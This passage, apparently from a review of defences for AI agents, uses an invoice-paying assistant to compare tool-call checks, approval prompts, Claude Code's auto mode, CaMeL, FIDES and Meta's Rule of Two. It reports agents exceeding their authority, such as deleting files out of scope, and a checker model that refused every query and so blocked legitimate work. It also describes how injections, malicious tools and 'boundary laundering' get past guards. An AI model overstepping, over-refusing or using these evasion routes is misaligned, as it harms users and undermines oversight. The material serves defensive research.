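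Even a check on where an argument came from can fail if the user has been fooled. In a separate test of ToolFence, 5 of 285 unauthorised calls got through, all from one task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord. The check passed the number because it came from the user.

#### Effects hidden inside a tool

An enforcement point receives a tool's name and arguments, but may not be able to inspect what the tool's code does with them. A currency converter might correctly convert the amount on an invoice and also send a copy of the invoice elsewhere. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that AIRGuard cannot enforce its policy on effects inside a tool's server without changes to that server.

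Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, tried to catch such tools before an agent uses them. They made malicious versions of eight open-source tools, each with the same description and visible function as the original. Their system judged each tool on its description, the operating-system calls it made and its effects in a trial run, and classified 88% of the 16 tools correctly. When the system also read the source code, it found more dangerous behaviour but blocked more harmless tools that had powerful capabilities. Sixteen tools are too few to estimate an error rate, but the test shows why a description is poor evidence of what a tool does.

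#### Policies that are wrong or too broad

Attacks got past AGENTCAP mostly through gaps in its policy, where the developers had not restricted an argument or had not labelled a field as untrusted. In other cases, the attacker only wanted the agent to write a particular reply, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. Policies can also be too strict by accident. AGENTCAP's analysis tool found that two conflicting rules made one customer-service operation impossible to use.

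A low attack success rate can hide a policy that is too broad. If the model ignores an injection, it never proposes the attacker's call, and the test does not reveal whether the check would have allowed it. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, therefore present a defence with calls that the agent never made and the task does not need. They weight each call by the harm it could do, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action involving money or other people. The score is:

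Leakage = total weight of unneeded calls allowed ÷ total weight of unneeded calls offered

Suppose the accounts assistant attempts two unneeded calls, one to open an old invoice (weight 1) and one to release a payment (weight 27). If a check allows only the first, the leakage is 1/28, or about 4%. If it allows only the second, the leakage is 27/28, or about 96%, although the check made one mistake in each case.

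Sharma and colleagues measured five defences on AgentDojo's 97 legitimate tasks. Two had leakage scores within 0.009 of each other, but the one with slightly less leakage completed 37 percentage points more of the tasks. A strict policy therefore need not prevent more legitimate work than a loose one, and much depends on whether it blocks the right calls.

#### Harmful sequences of permitted steps

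An agent may be allowed to read confidential records for one task and send e-mail for another, but should not do one right after the other. AIRGuard checks its log for such patterns, and AGENTCAP can forbid an agent from holding both permissions in the same session. Ravindran and Deochake tested 20 scenarios, some with one call and some with several. Their full set of rules classified all 20 correctly, but performance fell substantially when they removed the rules about combinations and about whether a tool's behaviour matched its description.

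Such rules cover only the combinations that somebody thought of. ToolFence did worst on AgentLAB, where attackers spread their instructions across several records and each step looks like a normal part of the work. Attacks succeeded 29.4% of the time, which was still the lowest rate among the 11 defences tested with that model. This suggests that long sequences are a problem for the whole approach.

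#### Guards that read untrusted text

Attackers can sometimes manipulate a guard that uses a language model. The model that writes ToolFence's policies never sees outside content, but a second model reviews proposals from an agent that has seen it. Li, Cao and Xiao found that attackers could make a malicious action look like a necessary step, and that the reviewer might then approve permissions that were too broad. ActGov's rules are fixed, but they rely on facts that a model extracts from context the attacker may have written. Zhang and colleagues limit that model to a fixed set of answers. This gives an attacker fewer ways to influence the result, but a wrong answer about where an account number came from could still let a payment through.

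AGENTCAP avoids this problem because it uses no model to make its decisions, but this requires its developers to label in advance which fields an outsider can write to.

### Asking a person

A check can pass a call to a person when the policy does not settle whether to allow it. If the accounts assistant finds a new account number on an invoice, for example, the manager can phone the supplier to confirm it. But people approve almost everything when an agent asks often. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

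Most approval prompts are probably for harmless commands, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. To test for carelessness, Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own files. Anthropic also had a product to promote as a replacement for the prompts. Still, the decline fits other research on warnings. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) summarises that research as finding that people pay less attention to repeated warnings.

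Some users avoid the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision, such as the name of a script but not what the script would do.

Asking people to write rules in advance does not necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved or rejected each action, a second relied on a model's review, and a third wrote standing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading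 private data. The group that wrote rules blocked the smallest share of the overreaching actions, 20 percentage points less than the group that decided on each action.

This seems to have happened because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they had to make most decisions while the agent was working. People approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran in this group. Approval fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because this group saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for the group asked to approve every action. The study compared whole designs, so it cannot show which feature made the difference.

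Repeated approvals are a poor guide to what a person wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that they may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure more than growing trust. A system that learned its policy from past approvals could permanently allow actions that people approved because they were tired or rushed.

People seem to look harder at larger decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety, but a rejection at least means somebody read the plan. For the accounts assistant, one weekly payment list that highlights unfamiliar accounts is likely to get more attention than a prompt for every invoice.

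### How auto mode replaces the prompts

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, the combination of filters that did well in Anthropic's browser tests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it decides on a call:

1. Read-only tools and edits to files inside the project run without further review.
2. A fast classifier examines everything else and answers yes or no. Anthropic tuned it to block when in doubt.
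3. If the fast classifier objects, the model reconsiders the same call with time to reason, and either allows or blocks it.
4. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. An attacker's text in a web page therefore never reaches it directly, and the agent cannot argue for its proposed action. This restriction also means the classifier often cannot determine the source of a value in a tool call, such as the account number in a draft payment.

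In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. An earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its authority. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

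In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found much higher miss rates in an independent test. They gave Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files or restarting services. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%.

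These results are compatible with Anthropic's 89%, because the dangerous commands were obvious in Anthropic's study but not here. A typical request was to delete old files for a range of projects, and it didn't mention that the agent was allowed to delete only the user's own files. Of the 143 excessive actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any tool's output, so a checker could only have guessed the rule.

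Yang and colleagues then added the missing rule to each request and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Product | Excessive actions approved, original request | With the rule stated | Legitimate actions blocked, original request | With the rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

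Stating the rule reduced both kinds of error, while using a stronger model did not reliably do so. With Claude Opus 5.5 as its checker, Claude Code missed 1 of 24 excessive actions, down from 10. But Opus 5.5 had refused to answer every time the second stage consulted it, and Claude Code counts a refusal as a block. In another set of tasks, Claude Code with this checker blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions, up from 23.

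When the agents repeated all the tasks with the rules stated, none of them proposed an excessive action in 384 runs. Stating the rules worked here, though a policy in the prompt barely helped in AIRGuard's results, because nobody was attacking the agents in these maintenance tasks. They had overstepped because they lacked a rule, and they followed it once they had it. An attacker's text gives the agent a reason to break the rule, so the firm should both tell the accounts assistant to pay only the accounts on file and have software compare each account number with the supplier's record.

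## Keeping untrusted text away from plans and sensitive data

Comparing account numbers works because someone at the firm knew in advance that they matter. Other defences limit what an invoice can influence in the first place. Some keep its text out of the model that plans the work, while others prevent an agent that has read it from accessing private data or contacting outsiders.

### A planner and a reader

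Willison proposed one such design, the Dual LLM pattern, in April 2023. It uses two models. The planner receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never receives outside text. The reader processes outside text and cannot call tools. When a task requires information from an invoice, the reader extracts it, and ordinary software stores the answer under a name such as "invoice summary 1". The planner receives only that name, which it can use to tell the software to display the summary.

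When one model plans and a separate model reads untrusted text, the planner cannot follow an instruction in an invoice because the invoice never enters its input. An injection can still affect the model that reads the invoice, but only by making it give a wrong answer. Marking sources inside a single model, by contrast, works only if the model handles text according to its marks.

An attacker can sometimes misdirect an agent without changing its plan, by making the reader return a wrong answer. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, relays an example from researchers at Google DeepMind. A user asks an agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner correctly decides to look up the address and send the document there. The reader then takes the address from the notes, but malicious text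 in them can make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent then follows the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

### How CaMeL runs a task

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025 to close that gap. It keeps the planner and the reader, and adds labels that record where each value came from and who may read it. The planner writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python before anyone opens an invoice. For the accounts assistant, the program might look like this:

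```
for invoice in read_invoices("this week"):
    details = ask_reader("Find order number, amount, bank account", invoice)
    order = read_order(details.order_number)
    if details.amount == order.amount:
        draft_payment(payee=details.bank_account, amount=details.amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program:

1. It fetches the invoices and labels each one with its source (the supplier) and its permitted readers (the accounts staff).
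2. It gives an invoice to the reader with a question and a fixed format for the answer. The answers inherit the invoice's labels.
3. It fetches the purchase order and compares the two amounts.
4. Before it drafts the payment, it gives the call and the labels on its arguments to a policy, a small function that returns "allow" or "deny".

If the firm's policy allows payments only to accounts from its own supplier records, it denies this call because the account number came from an invoice. It denies the call even if the invoice contains no hidden instruction and just lists a new account, which neither of Anthropic's filters would flag. Some systems that authorise individual calls also check where an argument came from, but their agents have usually read the invoice by then.

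CaMeL catches the bad payee only when the program reaches the payment. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check on the whole program before it calls any tool. Their software maps every path the program could take and searches the paths for violations of rules such as this one:

**AG**(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

**AG** means "at every point on every path", and a tainted value is one derived from untrusted data. The program above breaks the rule, so the planner would receive the path that breaks the rule and could rewrite the program to use the account on file. The amount also comes from the invoice and breaks the rule too, so the firm would have to relax the rule for amounts or take them from its own order records.

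### What CaMeL guarantees, and at what cost

CaMeL guarantees that outside text cannot add steps to the plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Outside text can still determine which planned branch runs. For example, whether the program drafts a payment may depend on the amount on an invoice. CaMeL's policies limit which data each tool call may use.

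The guarantee holds only if the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, because the planner reads both. If an employee pastes a supplier's e-mail into the request, the supplier's text reaches the planner. The policies also have to be right, and the interpreter has to track every dependency between values. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite work by Garby and colleagues showing that CaMeL's interpreter misses some dependencies, so a value can keep its "trusted" label even though an untrusted condition determined it.

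Papers differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as stopping nearly all attacks on AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) counts it among defences that reduce task completion on that benchmark by up to 30%. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 industrial asset-management tasks, using systems in which a main agent delegates to sub-agents. It lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without policies, so the whole loss came from separating the planner from the data.

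They also adapted AgentDojo to systems of several agents and ran 949 attacked cases with each model.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

The older models gained a great deal of protection on the benchmark, but GPT-5.5 gained none. GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable to other attacks, because the benchmark tests only a fixed set. A firm using a model this strong would be adding the protection to guard against attacks the benchmark doesn't contain.

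*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that, on newly generated cases, CaMeL reduced attack success from 17.5% to 2.5%, the lowest rate of any defence tested, but utility was only 27.5%. With PromptArmor, another defence, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and utility was 90%. Every rate in the test is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases. The difference in security between the two defences may therefore come down to two attacks, but the difference in utility is too large to be explained by a few cases.

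All the attacks that got past CaMeL in the multi-agent test exploited the same weakness. Suppose the main agent's program inserts the reader's summary of a supplier's invoice into a written instruction for a payments sub-agent. The sub-agent has its own planner, which treats the whole instruction as a request from its user, so the supplier's text has reached a planner. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions, it is possible in any such system that has more than one agent and reads untrusted data, even if every agent runs CaMeL.

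The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends values from tools through a separate channel that the sub-agent's planner cannot read. The interpreter rejects any written instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded against this version, but it lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average.

### How FIDES combines labels

Microsoft's FIDES uses labels too, but its planner chooses one call at a time, as an ordinary agent does. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it. Software combines the labels whenever it combines the data. If *z* derives from *x* and *y*, then:

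ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*)

The symbol ⊔ stands for the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both of the labels being combined. If any input is untrusted, the result is untrusted, and only people who may read every input may read the result. At the accounts firm, this rule could give the following labels.

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's record | Trusted | Clerk, manager, auditor |
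| Supplier's invoice | Untrusted | Clerk, manager, supplier |
| Record and invoice together | Untrusted | Clerk, manager |
| Payroll file | Trusted | Manager, HR officer |
| All three together | Untrusted | Manager |

Labels like these let software enforce limits on the provenance graph that Surapani and colleagues describe. Costa and colleagues propose two basic policies. An agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data led to it, and it may send data only to people allowed to read it. The second policy doesn't prevent an injection, but it limits what an injection can leak. A policy can also treat each argument differently. The firm could require a trusted payee for every payment but accept an untrusted reference number. A bank account taken from an invoice would then be rejected, as it is in CaMeL.

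If the planner read untrusted text such as an invoice directly, everything it proposed afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and gives the planner only their names. The planner can open a variable when it has to, but its later decisions then count as untrusted. It can also ask a question of a separate model that reads the text and can answer only yes or no. A policy may allow actions based on that answer, because an attacker who manipulates it controls only one bit.

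Costa and colleagues tested these ideas on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES with its policies off. With the policies on, no attacks succeeded once the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged. The next table shows the share of tasks the agents completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
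|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted data in variables recovered some of the performance lost to the policies, except in travel, where GPT-4o often misused the variables. OpenAI's o1, a better model, raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%. Some banking tasks failed by design because they ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to prevent.

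Kolluri and colleagues, also mostly at Microsoft, argue that such tables overstate the ordinary agent's usefulness, because in practice a person has to approve its consequential actions, while the agent with policies works alone. They built an agent, PRUDENTIA, on top of FIDES and gave its planner the policies so that it could account for them when planning. With the model o3-mini and no approvals allowed, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks and FIDES 50.1%. An ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3%.

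PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action that follows from it. For an e-mail with ten tasks, the user answers one question instead of ten. That should reduce fatigue, but a wrong answer can do more harm. A person who endorses an invoice vouches for all of its text, including any that is visible only to the model. The experiments assumed that the user would stop every malicious action, but people who supervise real agents approve nearly everything.

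### The Rule of Two

Labels and interpreters require a firm to rebuild its agent. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule that developers can apply to an ordinary agent by listing what it can do. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
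- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

Willison (2025) had warned four months earlier, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison was concerned with data theft, while Meta's version also covers changes of state, so it applies to a redirected payment even if no data leaves the firm.

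The accounts assistant has all three properties. The firm could try to remove any one of them.

| Property removed | What the firm would change | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| A | The assistant reads only documents that staff wrote or checked | Most of the benefit, since suppliers write the invoices |
| B | The assistant gets invoices but no orders or supplier records | Matching invoices to orders, which is the job |
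| C | The assistant only drafts a list, and a manager approves it | Some speed |

Removing C is the best choice, and the result is again the assistant with four permissions. Recording a match and drafting a list technically change state too, so the firm still has to judge which changes matter.

An e-mail assistant is a harder case because it reads messages from strangers, searches a private mailbox and sends replies. Meta suggests letting it read messages only from trusted senders, keeping private data from it, or letting it write only to trusted recipients unless a person checks the draft. Each option works, but none lets the assistant answer a new customer's question on its own. Meta accepts that some popular uses will not fit the rule, such as background tasks where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective.

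Meta also lets an agent change configuration partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connections before opening internal systems. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses machine-checked proofs to show that the timing matters. It models a "fence" that withdraws tools for the rest of a run. If the fence removes every tool an injection could use as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, an injection cannot leak anything the task itself would not have disclosed. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the attacker cannot time the agent's messages.

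A restriction imposed after the agent reads untrusted text but before it fetches any secrets can still fail, because the agent's memory may already hold private data from an earlier session. Meta's switch is therefore safe only if the browsing agent starts without such memories.

A fence doesn't work for an agent that has to reply to what it reads, because it removes the tool for replying. The alternative is to require the user's approval, and Dongol shows that the protection depends on what the user approves. If the user approves one use of the e-mail tool, an injection can use that approval to send private data, but if the user approves an exact message, the injected call can send only that message. These proofs cover leaks but not harmful actions that disclose nothing, so they do not show that the firm's payments would be safe.

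### Sandboxes and outbound limits

A sandbox limits the whole agent process to certain files and programs, without tracking individual pieces of data. An outbound network limit restricts which addresses the process can reach. Either one could have stopped the Copilot CLI attack. Willison lists more than a dozen AI products in which researchers demonstrated this general kind of data theft, and reports that the vendors usually fixed the problem by blocking the route through which data could leave.

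Finding every route by which an agent can leak data is difficult. Loading an image or showing the user a link can be enough, because the web address can contain the stolen text. Meta therefore suggests that an AI travel agent visit only addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it composed itself. For a research agent that has to visit arbitrary sites, Meta recommends a sandboxed browser with no logged-in accounts.

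Users often have to turn these protections on. The security company Sophos reports that the agent OpenClaw can run each session's tool calls in a separate container, but only if the user enables this. OpenClaw's documentation warns that the container is "not a perfect security boundary". The tool nono has the operating system enforce a list of permitted resources from the moment the agent starts, and keeps credentials out of the agent's memory. Its developers designed it for work on a programmer's own machine, not for long-running remote agents.

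The main weakness of a sandbox is that its controls are coarse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits e-mail, an injection can still send sensitive data in a plausible message. The sandbox treats a payment list sent to the manager the same as one sent to a competitor, whereas labels distinguish the two. But labels work only for data that passes through the interpreter, while a sandbox also confines any other code the agent runs, so a firm can use both.

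### Where separation breaks down

The agent has to plan before it reads untrusted text, and many tasks don't allow that. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures under CaMeL occurred because the plan was fixed too early. If an invoice refers to a credit note, an ordinary assistant would fetch it, but CaMeL's program does so only if the plan already allowed for credit notes. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes another research group's related designs, which deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

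The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the planner has to anticipate every pop-up and login page. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Their plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo. The agent kept at most 57% of frontier models' performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks.

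Labels also spread further than a firm might expect. Suppose the planner corrects its program to look up the order from the invoice number, the supplier from the order, and the bank account from the supplier's record. The account now comes from the firm's own files. But in FIDES, a tool's result inherits the labels of the arguments in the call, and the first lookup used a number that the supplier wrote. The account is therefore labelled untrusted, and the policy denies the payment again. This restriction matters because a supplier could quote someone else's order number and so choose whom the firm pays.

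The program could start from the firm's list of open orders instead, and use the invoices only to decide which orders to pay. The invoices would still influence whether a payment happens. Blocking that influence would be too restrictive, so FIDES restricts only direct flows of data. Costa and colleagues accept that an attacker may learn a little from the order in which an agent calls its tools.

Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date, which CaMeL's designers acknowledge is a burden on users. Willison, after two decades in application security, is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. Labeling fields as trusted or untrusted takes work too. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo targeted it, but a firm has no list of future attacks, so it has to work out who can write to each field.

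False content can spoil an answer without causing any forbidden action. Costa and colleagues give the example of an e-mail that tells the reader to return an empty summary. The agent sends the summary to the right person, and all the labels are correct. In agents that use a screen, a false observation can also send the program down a branch that the planner wrote for a different situation, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a defence that gives each branch its own permitted tools and destinations. If a branch's condition can depend only on an untrusted observation, the planner asks the user before committing to the plan.

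The accounts assistant is better protected than most because its program compares the amounts instead of asking a model whether they match. If text in an invoice causes the reader to report a false amount, the comparison will usually fail. But an invoice for the full amount of a genuine order will pass even if the supplier never delivered the goods, because the payee is on file and the amount is correct. A clerk with only the same documents would approve the payment too.
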